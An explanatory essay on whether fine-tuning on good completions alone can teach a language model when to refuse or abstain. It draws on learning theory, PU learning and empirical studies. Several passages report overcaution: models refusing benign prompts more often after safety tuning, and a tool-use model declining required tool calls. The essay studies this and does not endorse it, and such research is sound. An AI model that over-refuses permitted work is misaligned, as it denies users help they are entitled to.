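# Can a model learn when to refuse or abstain from good examples alone?

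## What the question asks

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by sampling one token at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues documents but doesn't consistently act as an assistant. They then train it further to respond to requests, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, developers collect prompts, pair each with a completion they regard as good, and adjust the model to make those completions more probable.

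Nearly all of those completions are answers, such as a recipe, a proof or a piece of code that somebody asked for. A deployed assistant also receives prompts it should not answer, because an answer would do harm, the model does not know the answer, or somebody else ought to decide. Declining is the general word for not answering. Researchers disagree about whether good completions alone can teach a model when to decline, and the disagreement is harder to follow because "good completions" can mean two different kinds of data.

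### What the SFT loss covers

Training works by reducing a number, the loss. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) gives the SFT loss in its usual form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,x)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\log p(x\mid q)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a prompt, $x$ is its completion in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $p(x\mid q)$ is the probability the model gives that completion. The loss is 0.69 for a completion with probability 0.5, 0.11 for one with probability 0.9, and zero for one with probability 1. Because the model works token by token, the log probability of a completion is a sum over its tokens. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), a method for training models to admit ignorance, averages that sum over the completion's tokens and leaves out the prompt.

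Completions missing from the dataset enter this formula only indirectly. The probabilities of all possible completions to a prompt add up to one, so raising the probability of the shown completion lowers the total probability of the others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the training signal at each position as an arrow from the model's current prediction to the token actually shown. Suppose the shown completion opens with "Sure", and the model had given a 5% probability to opening with "Sorry". The signal lowers the score for "Sorry" in proportion to that 5%. This effect is the same whether declining would have been a mistake or an acceptable alternative that the annotator didn't write, so the loss can't distinguish bad completions from ones that are merely absent.

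The loss has no term for prompts that the dataset omits, but training still changes the model's behaviour on them because every prompt runs through the same parameters. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a first-order account of this change. After one training step on prompt $x$, the shift in the model's predictions on another prompt $x'$ is roughly the product of three factors: the push at $x$, the current predictions at $x'$, and a kernel, which measures how similarly the network's outputs on the two prompts respond to a change in its parameters. Training on an answer to a chemistry exercise might therefore make the model more likely to explain how to make a poison, if the kernel between the two prompts is large. The kernel's size depends on the network and can't be determined from the loss formula.

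Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) formalise this gap in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. Their example has two possible responses, 0 and 1, and two hypotheses, one that only 0 is ever correct and one that both always are. The first is true, so every demonstration shows 0, and both hypotheses fit the demonstrations perfectly. A learner that maximises likelihood over every policy that either hypothesis permits will reproduce 0 on the prompts it has seen, but may output 1 on all the rest. They prove that for any number of demonstrations, there is a distribution of prompts on which some likelihood-maximising policy is almost never correct.

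This is a rather stylised worst case. Almost every test prompt is new, the class of permitted policies is enormous, and the maximiser in the result need not resemble the one that training a real network would find. Joshi and colleagues also show that maximum likelihood does well when the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small class known in advance, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. So performance on unseen prompts depends on what the learner has besides the demonstrations, which for a language model is its architecture and pretraining. Much of the disagreement over learning when to decline is about how much these contribute.

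### Three kinds of data

The simplest version of that theory assumes that every question has at least one correct answer. For a request to help with fraud, this assumption holds only if a refusal counts as a correct answer. Counting refusals as correct seems natural, but then it matters a great deal whether a dataset of good completions includes any.

Answer-only data contain no examples of declining. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses a mix that is close to answer-only as a stress test, with 10,000 records drawn from general instruction sets and school mathematics problems and no safety prompts. Half of the paper's default mix is safety prompts, and the model that wrote the completions was instructed to refuse these clearly and suggest a legitimate alternative. The default mix is still good-only data, because the developers want every completion in it, including the refusals, and none is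 labeled as bad.

Often the declining is a very small part. For *LIMA* (2023), an early demonstration that little fine-tuning data can go a long way, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) assembled 1,000 prompts and wrote partial or full refusals for 13 of them. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a recent Arabic-centred model, lists a fine-tuning pool of 174.4 billion tokens, of which the family labelled "safety and identity" makes up 0.11 billion, or about one token in 1,600. (The training run samples from that pool with its own weights, so the proportion the model saw may be different.)

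Graded data also include judgments of how good the completions are. *Olmo 3* (2025) trained a fully open model on the contrast between a "chosen" completion from a large model and a "rejected" one from a much smaller model. In a later stage, a verifier scored the model's own attempts, giving 1 or 0 for a mathematics answer and anything from 0 to 1 for open-ended chat. Both stages use completions that fall short as part of the training signal, which SFT never does.

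Data are good-only if the model sees only good examples in training, even if those examples were selected by grading. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models reports generating four attempts at each question under a prompt that allowed abstaining, then keeping only the fully correct answers and the abstentions. Every attempt was graded, but the remaining data contain no wrong answers to train the model against.

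"Can good examples teach declining?" is therefore two questions. For answer-only data, the question is whether a model can infer a limit from examples that all lie on one side of it. For good-only data with some declining, the question is one of ordinary generalisation: whether a model that has seen both behaviours will extend each to the right new prompts. A negative answer to one does not settle the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that training only on correct answers teaches a model to guess when it should admit ignorance, which is a claim about answer-only data. Their remedy keeps the same SFT loss but changes the completions, adding "I am sure" after some answers and "I am unsure" after others.

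Developers already treat a well-judged refusal as a good completion and a needless one as a defect. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a quality check that sends unnecessary refusals, like unsafe content, to exclusion, regeneration or further review. The same refusal can pass on one prompt and fail on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, says that imitation can reach whatever people can demonstrate but "cannot reach anything you can only judge". People can demonstrate refusals, but it is much less clear whether a model that imitates them also learns to judge when to refuse.

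### Refusal, abstention and deferral

A model refuses when it declines to answer because the answer would be harmful or against the rules. For example, it might refuse the prompt "Write a text message that will trick my grandmother into sending me her bank password," even though any current model could write the message. A model abstains when it declines because it does not know the answer or because the question has none. "Who taught chemistry at the municipal school in Ghent in 1931?" is a harmless question, but a model without the fact will produce a plausible name if it tries to answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction, though usage elsewhere is looser. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls all of these cases abstention and sorts them by whether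 the reason lies in the query, the model's knowledge or human values.

A system defers when it hands the decision to someone else. For example, a system asked whether the tumour in a biopsy is malignant may need to pass the case to a pathologist. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, compares such systems with human experts who admit they do not know and ask a colleague. Whether deferring is wise depends partly on how good the recipient is. If the pathologist makes more mistakes than the system on this sort of biopsy, passing the case on makes a wrong answer more likely.

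For training data, the main difference between refusal and abstention is whose facts settle the matter. The message to the grandmother is just as harmful whichever model writes it. Developers do set different rules, but the rules do not depend on what is stored in a model's weights, so one set of refusal examples can serve many models. The chemistry teacher's name may be known to one model and unknown to another. (Questions with a false premise or with missing information are an exception, since no model can answer them.)

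An example of good abstention for one model can thus be a bad example for another. If it was written for a weak model, it trains a stronger one to withhold what it knows. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by putting each training question to the model they are about to train. If its answer matches the reference, they put the question in the "certain" set, and otherwise in the "uncertain" set. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) refines the test by sampling several answers per question, since a model can get a single answer right by luck. The K2 Team instead labelled questions by type. A reviewing model marked a question "I don't know" if the answer depended on a particular product or on statistics without a clear date. Because these labels don't depend on the model being trained, they carry over between models but miss gaps specific to one model's knowledge.

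### How to decline and when

A model needs very little data to learn the wording of a refusal. LIMA was trained on 1,000 examples, 13 of them refusals, and responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It sometimes declined outright, for instance when asked for a celebrity's address. But it handled only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent safely, and Zhou and colleagues found it more likely to fail where the malice was implicit. Thirty prompts is a small test, and the 80% does not by itself show how much the 13 examples contributed. Still, the failures show that LIMA did not always recognise when to refuse, even though it could produce a refusal.

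A model can also learn to abstain when it should act. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on public examples of tool use, about 16% of which opened without a tool call. On 400 simple programming prompts that required a call, the original model made one every time, while the fine-tuned model made none on 374. After the researchers filtered the data, the model again made calls on every simple prompt. But it also made calls on 33 more of 240 prompts where no available tool was relevant, because the filter had removed examples of proper declining along with the misleading ones.

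Results for refusal follow the same pattern but are often less dramatic. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), with an SFT mix containing 5% refusals, one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 92.4% of harmful prompts, up from 69.9%, and 18.6% of benign prompts, up from 8.3%. The model got better at telling the two apart, as the gap between the rates widened by about 12 points, but much of the change was a general increase in refusals.

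Training with grades does not remove the difficulty. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for question answering with retrieved documents, includes three models that their developers had trained to abstain using preferences or rewards. Each abstained correctly more often than the model it started from but attempted fewer of the questions it could have answered. None clearly improved on the existing trade-off between attempting and abstaining. Greater general ability may not teach a model when to abstain either. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of that year, which newer ones have since replaced. It found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining and that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average.

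### Measuring it

Telling a model that knows when to decline from one that merely declines a lot takes more than one number. Coverage is the share of prompts that the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Over-refusal is declining a prompt that the model should have answered, and its rate is the share of such prompts that the model declines. (Wen and colleagues call this rate over-conservativeness, and report one minus the selective risk as "reliable accuracy".)

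Suppose a model receives 1,000 prompts. It can answer 800 correctly and will get the other 200 wrong if it tries.

| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Decline everything | 0% | undefined | 100% |
| Decline the right 200 | 80% | 0% | 0% |

A test that counted only wrong answers would give a perfect score to a model that declines everything. Coverage can also mislead. A model that declines 200 of 1,000 prompts at random turns away, on average, 160 it could have answered and 40 it could not, which leaves 640 right answers and 160 wrong ones. Its coverage is 80%, the same as the ideal policy's, but its selective risk is still 20% and its over-refusal rate is 20%. It has learned how to decline and how often, but not when. The same arithmetic applies to refusal if a harmful completion counts as an error. A system that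 scores its own confidence can also trade coverage against risk by moving the threshold below which it declines.

### Six views

One view is that good examples alone cannot teach a model when to decline, because data with no bad completions are equally consistent with a model that answers everything and one that declines when it should. Others hold that what the data leave out is informative, and that methods such as positive-unlabeled learning, which separates two classes using labelled members of only one, can exploit the omission. Some would leave the fine-tuning data unchanged and use the model's confidence in its answer to decide whether it should decline. Others think pretraining already teaches a model when to decline, so fine-tuning only has to bring the behaviour out. A more cautious view is that the good completions must include examples of refusal or abstention. The last view is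 that demonstrations of any kind are insufficient, and that a model learns when to decline only if wrong answers are penalised.

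## The view that good examples cannot show where answering should stop

If a model declines too much, a good answer to a prompt it would have declined is evidence against its policy, but if it answers too much, good answers are never evidence against its policy, because the policy already allows all of them. Learning theorists had studied this asymmetry for decades before anyone fine-tuned a language model, and the case that good examples cannot teach a model where to stop answering rests mainly on their theorems. Nobody disputes the theorems, but people disagree about whether their assumptions hold for language models.

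### Guesses that no example refutes

E. Mark Gold set out the basic model in 1967 to study how a learner could work out a language from its sentences alone, and Dana Angluin found in 1980 exactly when the learner can succeed. The model is a game over a known list of candidate languages, where a "language" is a set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language, K, and shows the learner its strings one at a time. The adversary can show them in any order and repeat them, but must eventually show every string in K. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It *identifies K in the limit* if from some point on it names K every time. The learner is never told whether a guess was right, and never sees a string marked as outside K. To apply the game to fine-tuning, we can treat each string as a prompt together with a completion, and K as the set of all acceptable pairs.

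Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difficulty using whole numbers instead of strings. The first language contains the multiples of 1, the second the multiples of 2, and so on. Suppose K is the even numbers and the adversary shows 4, 10, 2, 8. A learner that guessed "multiples of 3" must drop the guess at 4, and one that guessed "multiples of 4" must drop it at 10. But no example will ever contradict the guess "multiples of 1", which is every positive whole number. A learner that keeps a list of every candidate that fits the examples will therefore never remove the candidates that are too large.

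For this collection, a slightly better learner avoids the problem by naming the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far, which is 4 after the first number and 2 from then on. Angluin's condition for when such a strategy works is that every candidate has a finite set of members that no strictly smaller candidate also contains. For the multiples of *i*, the single number *i* is such a set, so the learner can safely prefer the smallest candidate that fits.

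A small change defeats every learner. Suppose the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. If the numbers represent the difficulty of a question, each finite candidate is a policy of answering up to some difficulty, and the infinite one is a policy of answering everything. The adversary shows 1 repeatedly until the learner names {1}, which it must eventually do because {1} might be the right policy. The adversary then shows 2 until the learner names {1, 2}, then 3, and so on. The adversary eventually shows every number, so the right policy was to answer everything, yet the learner keeps returning to policies with a limit. A learner could avoid this by settling on "answer everything" once it sees the number 100, but then it would be wrong if the limit was 100. Gold's own negative result rests on an argument of this kind.

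### From identifying a language to detecting errors

Karbasi and colleagues adapt the game to language models by introducing a detector, which receives correct statements from K one at a time and can check whether a given string is among a language model's outputs. After finitely many steps, the detector must settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces anything outside K. They prove that for a countable collection of languages, such a detector exists if and only if the collection is identifiable in the limit.

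In the easy half of the proof, a learner that identifies K tests the model's outputs against its current guess, checking more strings over time. The other half builds an identifier out of a detector. At each step, the identifier runs the detector on every candidate that fits the examples so far, treating the candidate as a language model's set of outputs. The examples eventually eliminate every candidate that lacks some string of K, and the detector eventually flags every candidate that contains strings outside K. The identifier names the first candidate that passes both tests. A detector therefore exists for the multiples, although Karbasi and colleagues remark in passing that none does. In the difficulty game, a detector would have to decide whether a model that answers everything is making mistakes, and the same adversary can make the detector raise false alarms forever.

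Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for every countable collection if errors are labelled. In this setting, the adversary must list every string in the domain and label each one as inside or outside K. The detector waits for a string that is labelled as outside K and that the model would output. If the model makes errors, one of them eventually appears in the list, and if it makes none, the detector never raises an alarm. They conclude that negative examples are "fundamentally necessary" for automated detection.

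Part of this sharp contrast comes from how much information the detector gets in the second game. The list eventually includes a label for every possible string, so the detector doesn't need to learn anything. Graded data for a real model cover only a tiny fraction of the possible completions, and the theorem puts no bound on how long the detector may have to wait. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs. The result is therefore better evidence that correct statements alone are not enough than that a realistic number of labels is enough.

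One objection to the difficulty game is that its adversary watches the learner's guesses and chooses its next number to cause the most trouble, which no dataset does. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, instead draw the strings at random from a fixed distribution that covers K. They look for a generator that, as the sample grows, stops producing strings outside K and can produce every string in K that is not in the sample. They call the second property breadth, and they prove that for most collections no generator in a large class, which includes models that generate text token by token, has both properties.

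Either property is easy to get without the other. A model that writes only "I am a language model" makes no errors. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved a more useful result in 2024: for every countable collection, some algorithm eventually produces only new, correct strings. Their algorithm avoids errors by gradually narrowing its range, which amounts to declining to say much that it could have said correctly. Kalavasis and colleagues show that labelled strings from outside K make errorless generation with breadth possible again for every countable collection.

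The models in both of these works generate strings without prompts. Karbasi and colleagues expect their results to extend to prompted models but do not prove it. This gap seems especially important for breadth, since an assistant needs only one good response to each prompt and doesn't have to be able to produce all of them. The results below include prompts, or at least inputs that can stand for them.

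### Learning a limit approximately

Gold's learner must identify K exactly and eventually settle on that answer, but an assistant would only need to put the line in nearly the right place. Leslie Valiant proposed a model with this weaker aim in 1984, and it grew into the theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. In the textbook version, the learner sees both positive and negative examples. But Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that Valiant's original learner saw only positive examples, though it could also query whether any item it chose belonged to the target. B. K. Natarajan studied the version without queries in 1987.

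Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, give the modern definition. In the language of declining, the target $\ell$ is the set of prompts that a model should answer, and it belongs to a known class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible policies. Prompts come from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$, but the learner sees only the ones that fall inside $\ell$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must output a policy $h$ with

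$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[h(x)\neq \ell(x)\right]\leq\varepsilon .$$

The error is measured over the whole prompt distribution, so it includes both answering prompts that should be declined and declining prompts that should be answered. The number of examples may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but the same number must suffice for every distribution and every target in the class.

There is a natural safe strategy. Given a sample $S$, the learner considers every policy in the class that answers all of $S$, and answers a new prompt only if every one of those policies would:

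$$\mathrm{Clos}(S)=\bigcap_{h\in\mathcal{H},\; S\subseteq h} h .$$

This is the closure rule. It never answers a prompt it should have declined, because the true policy is among those it checks, so all its errors are over-refusals. By the 1990s, theorists had shown that the rule makes few of these errors, and so learns a class from positive examples alone, exactly when the family of all finite intersections of the class's members has finite VC dimension. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family can divide into "answer" and "decline" in every possible way.) If the closure rule cannot learn a class this way, no other rule can.

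The first case is a limit on difficulty. Each prompt has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the right policy is to answer everything up to some unknown threshold. The closure rule answers up to the hardest example it has seen, so it over-refuses only the prompts between that example and the true threshold. This gap contains more than 1% of the prompts that deserve answers only if every example missed the hardest 1% of them. With 300 examples, the probability of that is at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A few hundred good answers therefore locate the limit quite well, with no examples of declining. Every learner in Gold's game failed on this same kind of limit. Here the learner no longer has to decide whether there is a limit just beyond the hardest example, because a small gap leads to few wrong refusals.

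This can fail with only two features. Suppose each prompt is a point in the plane, and the right policy is to answer everything on one side of some straight line. Let all the prompts lie on a circle. A straight line can always separate a new point on the circle from all the examples. Some policy that fits the data therefore declines the new prompt, so the closure rule declines it too. The rule answers everything inside the polygon whose corners are the examples, but that polygon touches the circle only at its corners. If the prompts are spread smoothly over the circle, the learner will decline every new one, however many examples it has seen.

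A bolder learner does no better in the worst case. Suppose there are 100,000 evenly spaced points on the circle and the learner gets 1,000 examples. In one world, it should answer every point, and all points are equally common. In a second world, it should decline one point, picked at random, which makes up half of all prompts in deployment. The examples look almost the same in both worlds, because the learner never sees the forbidden prompt in the second and would probably have missed it in the first. A learner that over-refuses at most 10% of prompts in the first world must answer at least 90% of the points. In the second world, it will then usually answer the forbidden prompt and be wrong on half of all prompts. Labelled examples drawn from deployment would remove the problem, because half of them would be the forbidden prompt on average, and the chance of missing it in ten examples is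 1 in 1,024.

The second world, where half of deployment is missing from the training data, is less contrived than it looks. Answer-only data leave out the prompts that call for declining, and the learner can't tell from the rest how common those prompts were or what they looked like. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) prove that half-planes remain unlearnable even if a known minimum share of all prompts deserves an answer. Their main result, however, is that half-planes become learnable if the learner also has a suitable sample of unlabelled prompts.

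Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues show the difficulty in an even simpler class. It contains the policy of answering every prompt and, for each prompt, the policy of answering all the others. The VC dimension is 1, so a learner with labelled examples needs very few of them. But when there are infinitely many prompts, Valiant's learner fails on this class even though it can also ask questions, because each question about a single prompt rules out only one possible exception. His model forbids answering the exception, however rare it is, so it is stricter than the PAC definition above. Questions do make half-planes learnable, because each reply about a well-chosen point narrows down where the line can be.

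One objection is that these learners know far too little. The learner on the circle knows only that some straight line separates the prompts, while a language model already knows a great deal about what kinds of request people decline. In the theorems, prior knowledge takes the form of a smaller class $\mathcal{H}$, which can help, since every finite class is learnable from positive examples. But the number of examples needed may still be large. With 100,000 prompts and at most one exception, the class has only 100,001 policies, yet the learner needs a number of examples comparable to the number of prompts, as the circle case shows. More informative prior knowledge, such as a strong expectation that instructions for poisons are off limits, would remove the difficulty. A defender of the negative view can accept this and reply that the limit then comes from the expectation rather than the examples,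 since the theorems are about what good examples add to what the learner already knows.

The closure rule also assumes that the learner may output any policy, whereas fine-tuning has to choose among the policies that one network can represent. In a minimal example from Ben-David and colleagues, only two policies are available. Both answer cooking questions, but one also answers medical questions and the other also answers legal ones. All the examples are about cooking. The safe policy is to answer only cooking questions, but it isn't available, so the learner must choose between medicine and law with no information about which is forbidden. Sometimes randomness can reduce such a risk. Natarajan had conjectured that learners restricted to the given class of policies gain nothing from permission to answer a few prompts wrongly. Ben-David and colleagues refuted this in June 2026 with a learner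 that spreads its unavoidable mistakes over so many prompts that each mistake is unlikely. For learners without randomness, *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) shows that for some classes the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle whether a successful learner exists. Those classes need enormous domains, however, and written prompts form only a countable one, where the question has a definite answer.

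### An acceptable response that nobody demonstrates

So far the learner has only had to decide whether to answer. In fine-tuning, it sees one good completion per prompt and none of the other acceptable ones. Those may include "I don't know", which annotators seldom write when they know the answer.

Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*. Each input has a set of correct labels, and a prediction succeeds if it is in the set. They compare three kinds of learner. The first sees the full set for each training input, the second sees a single correct label chosen by a demonstrator, and the third proposes a label and is told whether it is correct.

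One of their examples has three labels. Under every possible target but one, label 1 is correct for every input, and so is exactly one of labels 2 and 3, which varies between inputs without any pattern. Under the remaining target, labels 2 and 3 are both correct for every input and label 1 never is. If the demonstrator never shows label 1, then under the first kind of target it shows whichever of 2 and 3 is correct. Under the remaining target it can show exactly the same sequence, since both labels are correct. The learner therefore cannot tell which kind of target it faces, however much data it gets.

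Hanneke and colleagues turn this into a lower bound by letting the exceptional target occur with probability 1/3. For an input that the learner has not seen, label 1 is then wrong with probability 1/3. Labels 2 and 3 are each wrong with probability 1/3 as well, because each is wrong half the time under the other targets, which have probability 2/3. With $n$ equally likely inputs and $m$ demonstrations, every learner has an expected error of at least

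$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{m}.$$

For a million inputs and a thousand demonstrations, this is 0.333. But a learner identifies the kind of target and makes no errors after that if it gets either the full set of correct labels for one input or the answer to one query about whether label 1 is correct.

If label 1 stands for "I don't know", and labels 2 and 3 for two candidate answers, the example describes a learner that cannot find out whether admitting ignorance is acceptable, because the demonstrator always knows the answer. This is an interpretation, since Hanneke and colleagues attach no meaning to the labels. The exceptional target fits it a little awkwardly, because it describes a world in which both answers are right and only admitting ignorance is wrong. The scoring also fits awkwardly, because a learner that knew label 1 was acceptable could output it every time and get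 a perfect score, although an assistant that always said "I don't know" would be useless. The learner in this example therefore lacks the knowledge that declining is permitted, and the example does not address when declining is better than answering.

Their general theorem has the same structure as the closure rule. If each input has at most $k$ correct labels, a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to $k+1$ of its members are learnable from full sets. When a demonstrator shows only labels that several targets share, the learner can't tell which target is true, so to succeed it has to find labels that satisfy all of them. In the three-label example, an ordinary target and the exceptional one share only one label for each input. That label is 2 or 3 without any pattern, so no learner can predict it for a new input. Even learnable classes can require many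 more demonstrations than full sets. In the worst case, with two correct labels per input, halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations, while a learner with full sets needs only about twice as many examples.

Joshi and colleagues prove a result that seems to show the opposite. If the rule for which answers are correct comes from a finite class, the number of correct demonstrations a suitable learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class, divided by the target error. A neural network has finitely many parameters of finite precision, so it can represent only finitely many rules, but this is not enough to dismiss the examples built on unlimited classes. With $n$ inputs, the three-label class has $2^n+1$ members, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about $n$, so the guarantee starts to help only when there are about as many demonstrations as possible inputs.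 This agrees with the lower bound. Joshi and colleagues suggest counting 32 bits for each parameter of the network that represents the rule. For a billion parameters and an error of 5%, this comes to hundreds of billions of demonstrations. Networks learn from far fewer, so counting parameters is a poor guide to what they can learn, and the finiteness of the class settles little either way.

A more important limit on this guarantee is that Joshi and colleagues test the learner on prompts from the same distribution as its training prompts. If annotators collected only prompts that deserve answers, a learner could satisfy the guarantee perfectly and still answer every request for help with deceiving someone. The positive-only PAC model, by contrast, tests the learner on kinds of prompts that its training data exclude, which explains much of the pessimism in its results.

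### Facts without a pattern

The results so far concern data that need not include any examples of declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that holds even if the data contain many honest admissions of ignorance. The paper analyses pretraining, but it models the data as prompts and responses, a description that would also fit a fine-tuning set.

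In their "arbitrary facts" model, each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other prompt. Birthdays are the standard example, because knowing a million of them doesn't help predict another. In the training data, the response to a prompt is the correct answer with some fixed probability, which may differ between prompts, and "I don't know" otherwise. Both responses are valid, and only a wrong answer counts as an error.

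The bound depends on the *singleton rate*, which is the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once in the data, divided by the total number of examples. It goes back to an idea of Alan Turing's for estimating how much of a distribution one has not seen yet. If many of the birds in a survey belong to species that turned up only once, the next bird is quite likely to be of a new species. In the same way, if one training example in five gives a birthday that appears nowhere else, about one new example in five will give a birthday that the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that with probability at least 99%, any algorithm that learns from $N$ examples produces a model whose error rate satisfies

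$$\mathrm{err}+\delta\;\geq\; s-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

Here $s$ is the singleton rate, $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a prompt (the smallest such number, if prompts differ), and $\delta$ is the miscalibration term. $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model produces responses to which it gives a probability above a certain cutoff (1/364 for birthdays) and how often those responses occur in the data distribution.

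Each birthday question has 364 possible wrong answers. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and a billion examples, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0050, so the model gives a wrong date for at least 19% of prompts, minus the miscalibration term. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated learner whose error rate stays at about 20%.

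The honest replies don't help because they contain no information about what the model knows. Whether the reply for a particular birthday is "I don't know" depends on who happened to write that line, not on whether the model has seen the date elsewhere. A model that matches the data will say "I don't know" about as often as the writers did. For birthdays it has never seen, it will still give a date about as often as they did, and that date will almost always be wrong.

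With a million examples, the third term is 0.118, and the guaranteed error falls to under 8%. Below about 330,000 examples, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound no longer guarantees any error. Most of the fine-tuning sets in the studies above are much smaller than that. The bound also assumes independence, which suits birthdays and dissertation titles. But harmful requests resemble one another, so the bound has little bearing on refusal.

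A model can avoid all errors by being miscalibrated, for example by always saying "I don't know". Suppose that 60% of the training responses are dates and 40% are admissions of ignorance. This model gives a high probability only to "I don't know", which it produces 100% of the time but which makes up 40% of the data, so $\delta$ is 0.6 and the bound drops far below zero. Ordinary training moves a model away from this policy, because the policy gives zero probability to every date in the data, which makes its loss infinite. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that minimising the usual loss tends to make $\delta$ small, since a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

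A less drastic way to escape the bound is to use a lookup table that gives the date for every birthday it has seen and says "I don't know" about the rest. It never errs, and it answers everything that anyone could answer from the data. It is also miscalibrated, because it declines every unseen birthday while the data's distribution supplies a date for some of them. The miscalibration is only about the singleton rate, which is just enough to cancel the bound. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point with a model that consults a question-answer database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else, and they conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models. In the birthday case, good examples do contain enough information for nearly ideal abstention. But the lookup table also uses a rule that no example states, which is to say "I don't know" whenever it has no record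 of the answer. To follow that rule, a language model would need some way to tell which facts it has stored.

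## The view that what the data leave out is informative

Most of the learners in those theorems get only the good examples. They can't distinguish a prompt that annotators read and skipped from one that no annotator ever saw, so they can infer very little from a gap in the data. Research on positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, and on robots that learn from demonstrations, starts from the idea that a gap becomes evidence once the learner has information about what could have filled it. If annotators had the chance to answer 1,000 requests for help with fraud and answered none, a learner that has a record of those 1,000 can infer that something stopped the annotators, though it is hard to work out what.

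### Learning from an unlabelled pool

A PU learner receives labelled examples of the positive class and an unlabelled pool of both positives and negatives. In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2020) give the example of medical records. A record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a patient with no diagnosis may be healthy or may never have gone to a doctor.

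For declining, we can call a prompt positive if an assistant should answer it. The labelled positives are the prompts that annotators answered, and the pool is the rest of the prompts they could have chosen. Let $y=1$ mean that a prompt deserves an answer and $s=1$ that an annotator wrote one. If annotators never answer a prompt that they should decline, then

$$\Pr(s=1\mid x)=\Pr(s=1\mid y=1,x)\cdot\Pr(y=1\mid x).$$

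The first factor on the right is the *propensity score*, which is the chance that a prompt gets a demonstration if it deserves one. Most PU methods assume that this chance is the same number $c$ for every positive prompt. This is the "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption, and it gives the relation that Bekker and Davis credit to Elkan and Noto's work of 2008:

$$\Pr(s=1\mid x)=c\cdot\Pr(y=1\mid x).$$

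The left side is easy to estimate. The learner trains an ordinary classifier to tell the labelled prompts from the pool, treating everything in the pool as negative, and then divides the classifier's output by $c$. A learner that doesn't know $c$ can still rank the prompts correctly, because a prompt that is more likely to have a demonstration is also more likely to deserve an answer.

Suppose a developer collects 4,000 prompts, 1,000 from each of four groups, and $c$ is 0.3.

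| Group | Prompts answered | Rate | Rate divided by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 300 | 30% | 100% |
| School mathematics | 300 | 30% | 100% |
| Tax law | 60 | 6% | 20% |
| Making poisons | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Without any examples of declining, the learner correctly infers that it should answer every question about cooking or mathematics and no request about poisons. It also infers that it should answer only one tax question in five, which might be right if most tax questions were requests for help with evasion.

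But suppose that every tax question was proper and the developer had hired very few people who knew tax law. The propensity score for tax questions was then 6%, and the learner should have divided by 0.06 to get 100%. It divided by 0.3 instead and got 20%, which underestimates the number of answerable tax questions by 800. If it declines any prompt that is more likely than not to be negative, it will decline every tax question. The problem is even worse for a group with no demonstrations. If none of the annotators reads Welsh, the learner can't distinguish a Welsh question about making soup from a request for poison.

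SCAR often fails outside language models too. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) gives the example of drug side effects, which some patients are more likely to report than others because of their age or social position. A weaker assumption lets the propensity score vary with an example's features, and a learner given the scores can still correct for them. A developer could estimate the scores by recording which prompts each annotator saw and what that annotator was competent to answer. Asking annotators why they skipped a prompt would be more direct, but a skip marked "nobody should answer this" is a labelled negative, so the learner would no longer be relying on omissions.

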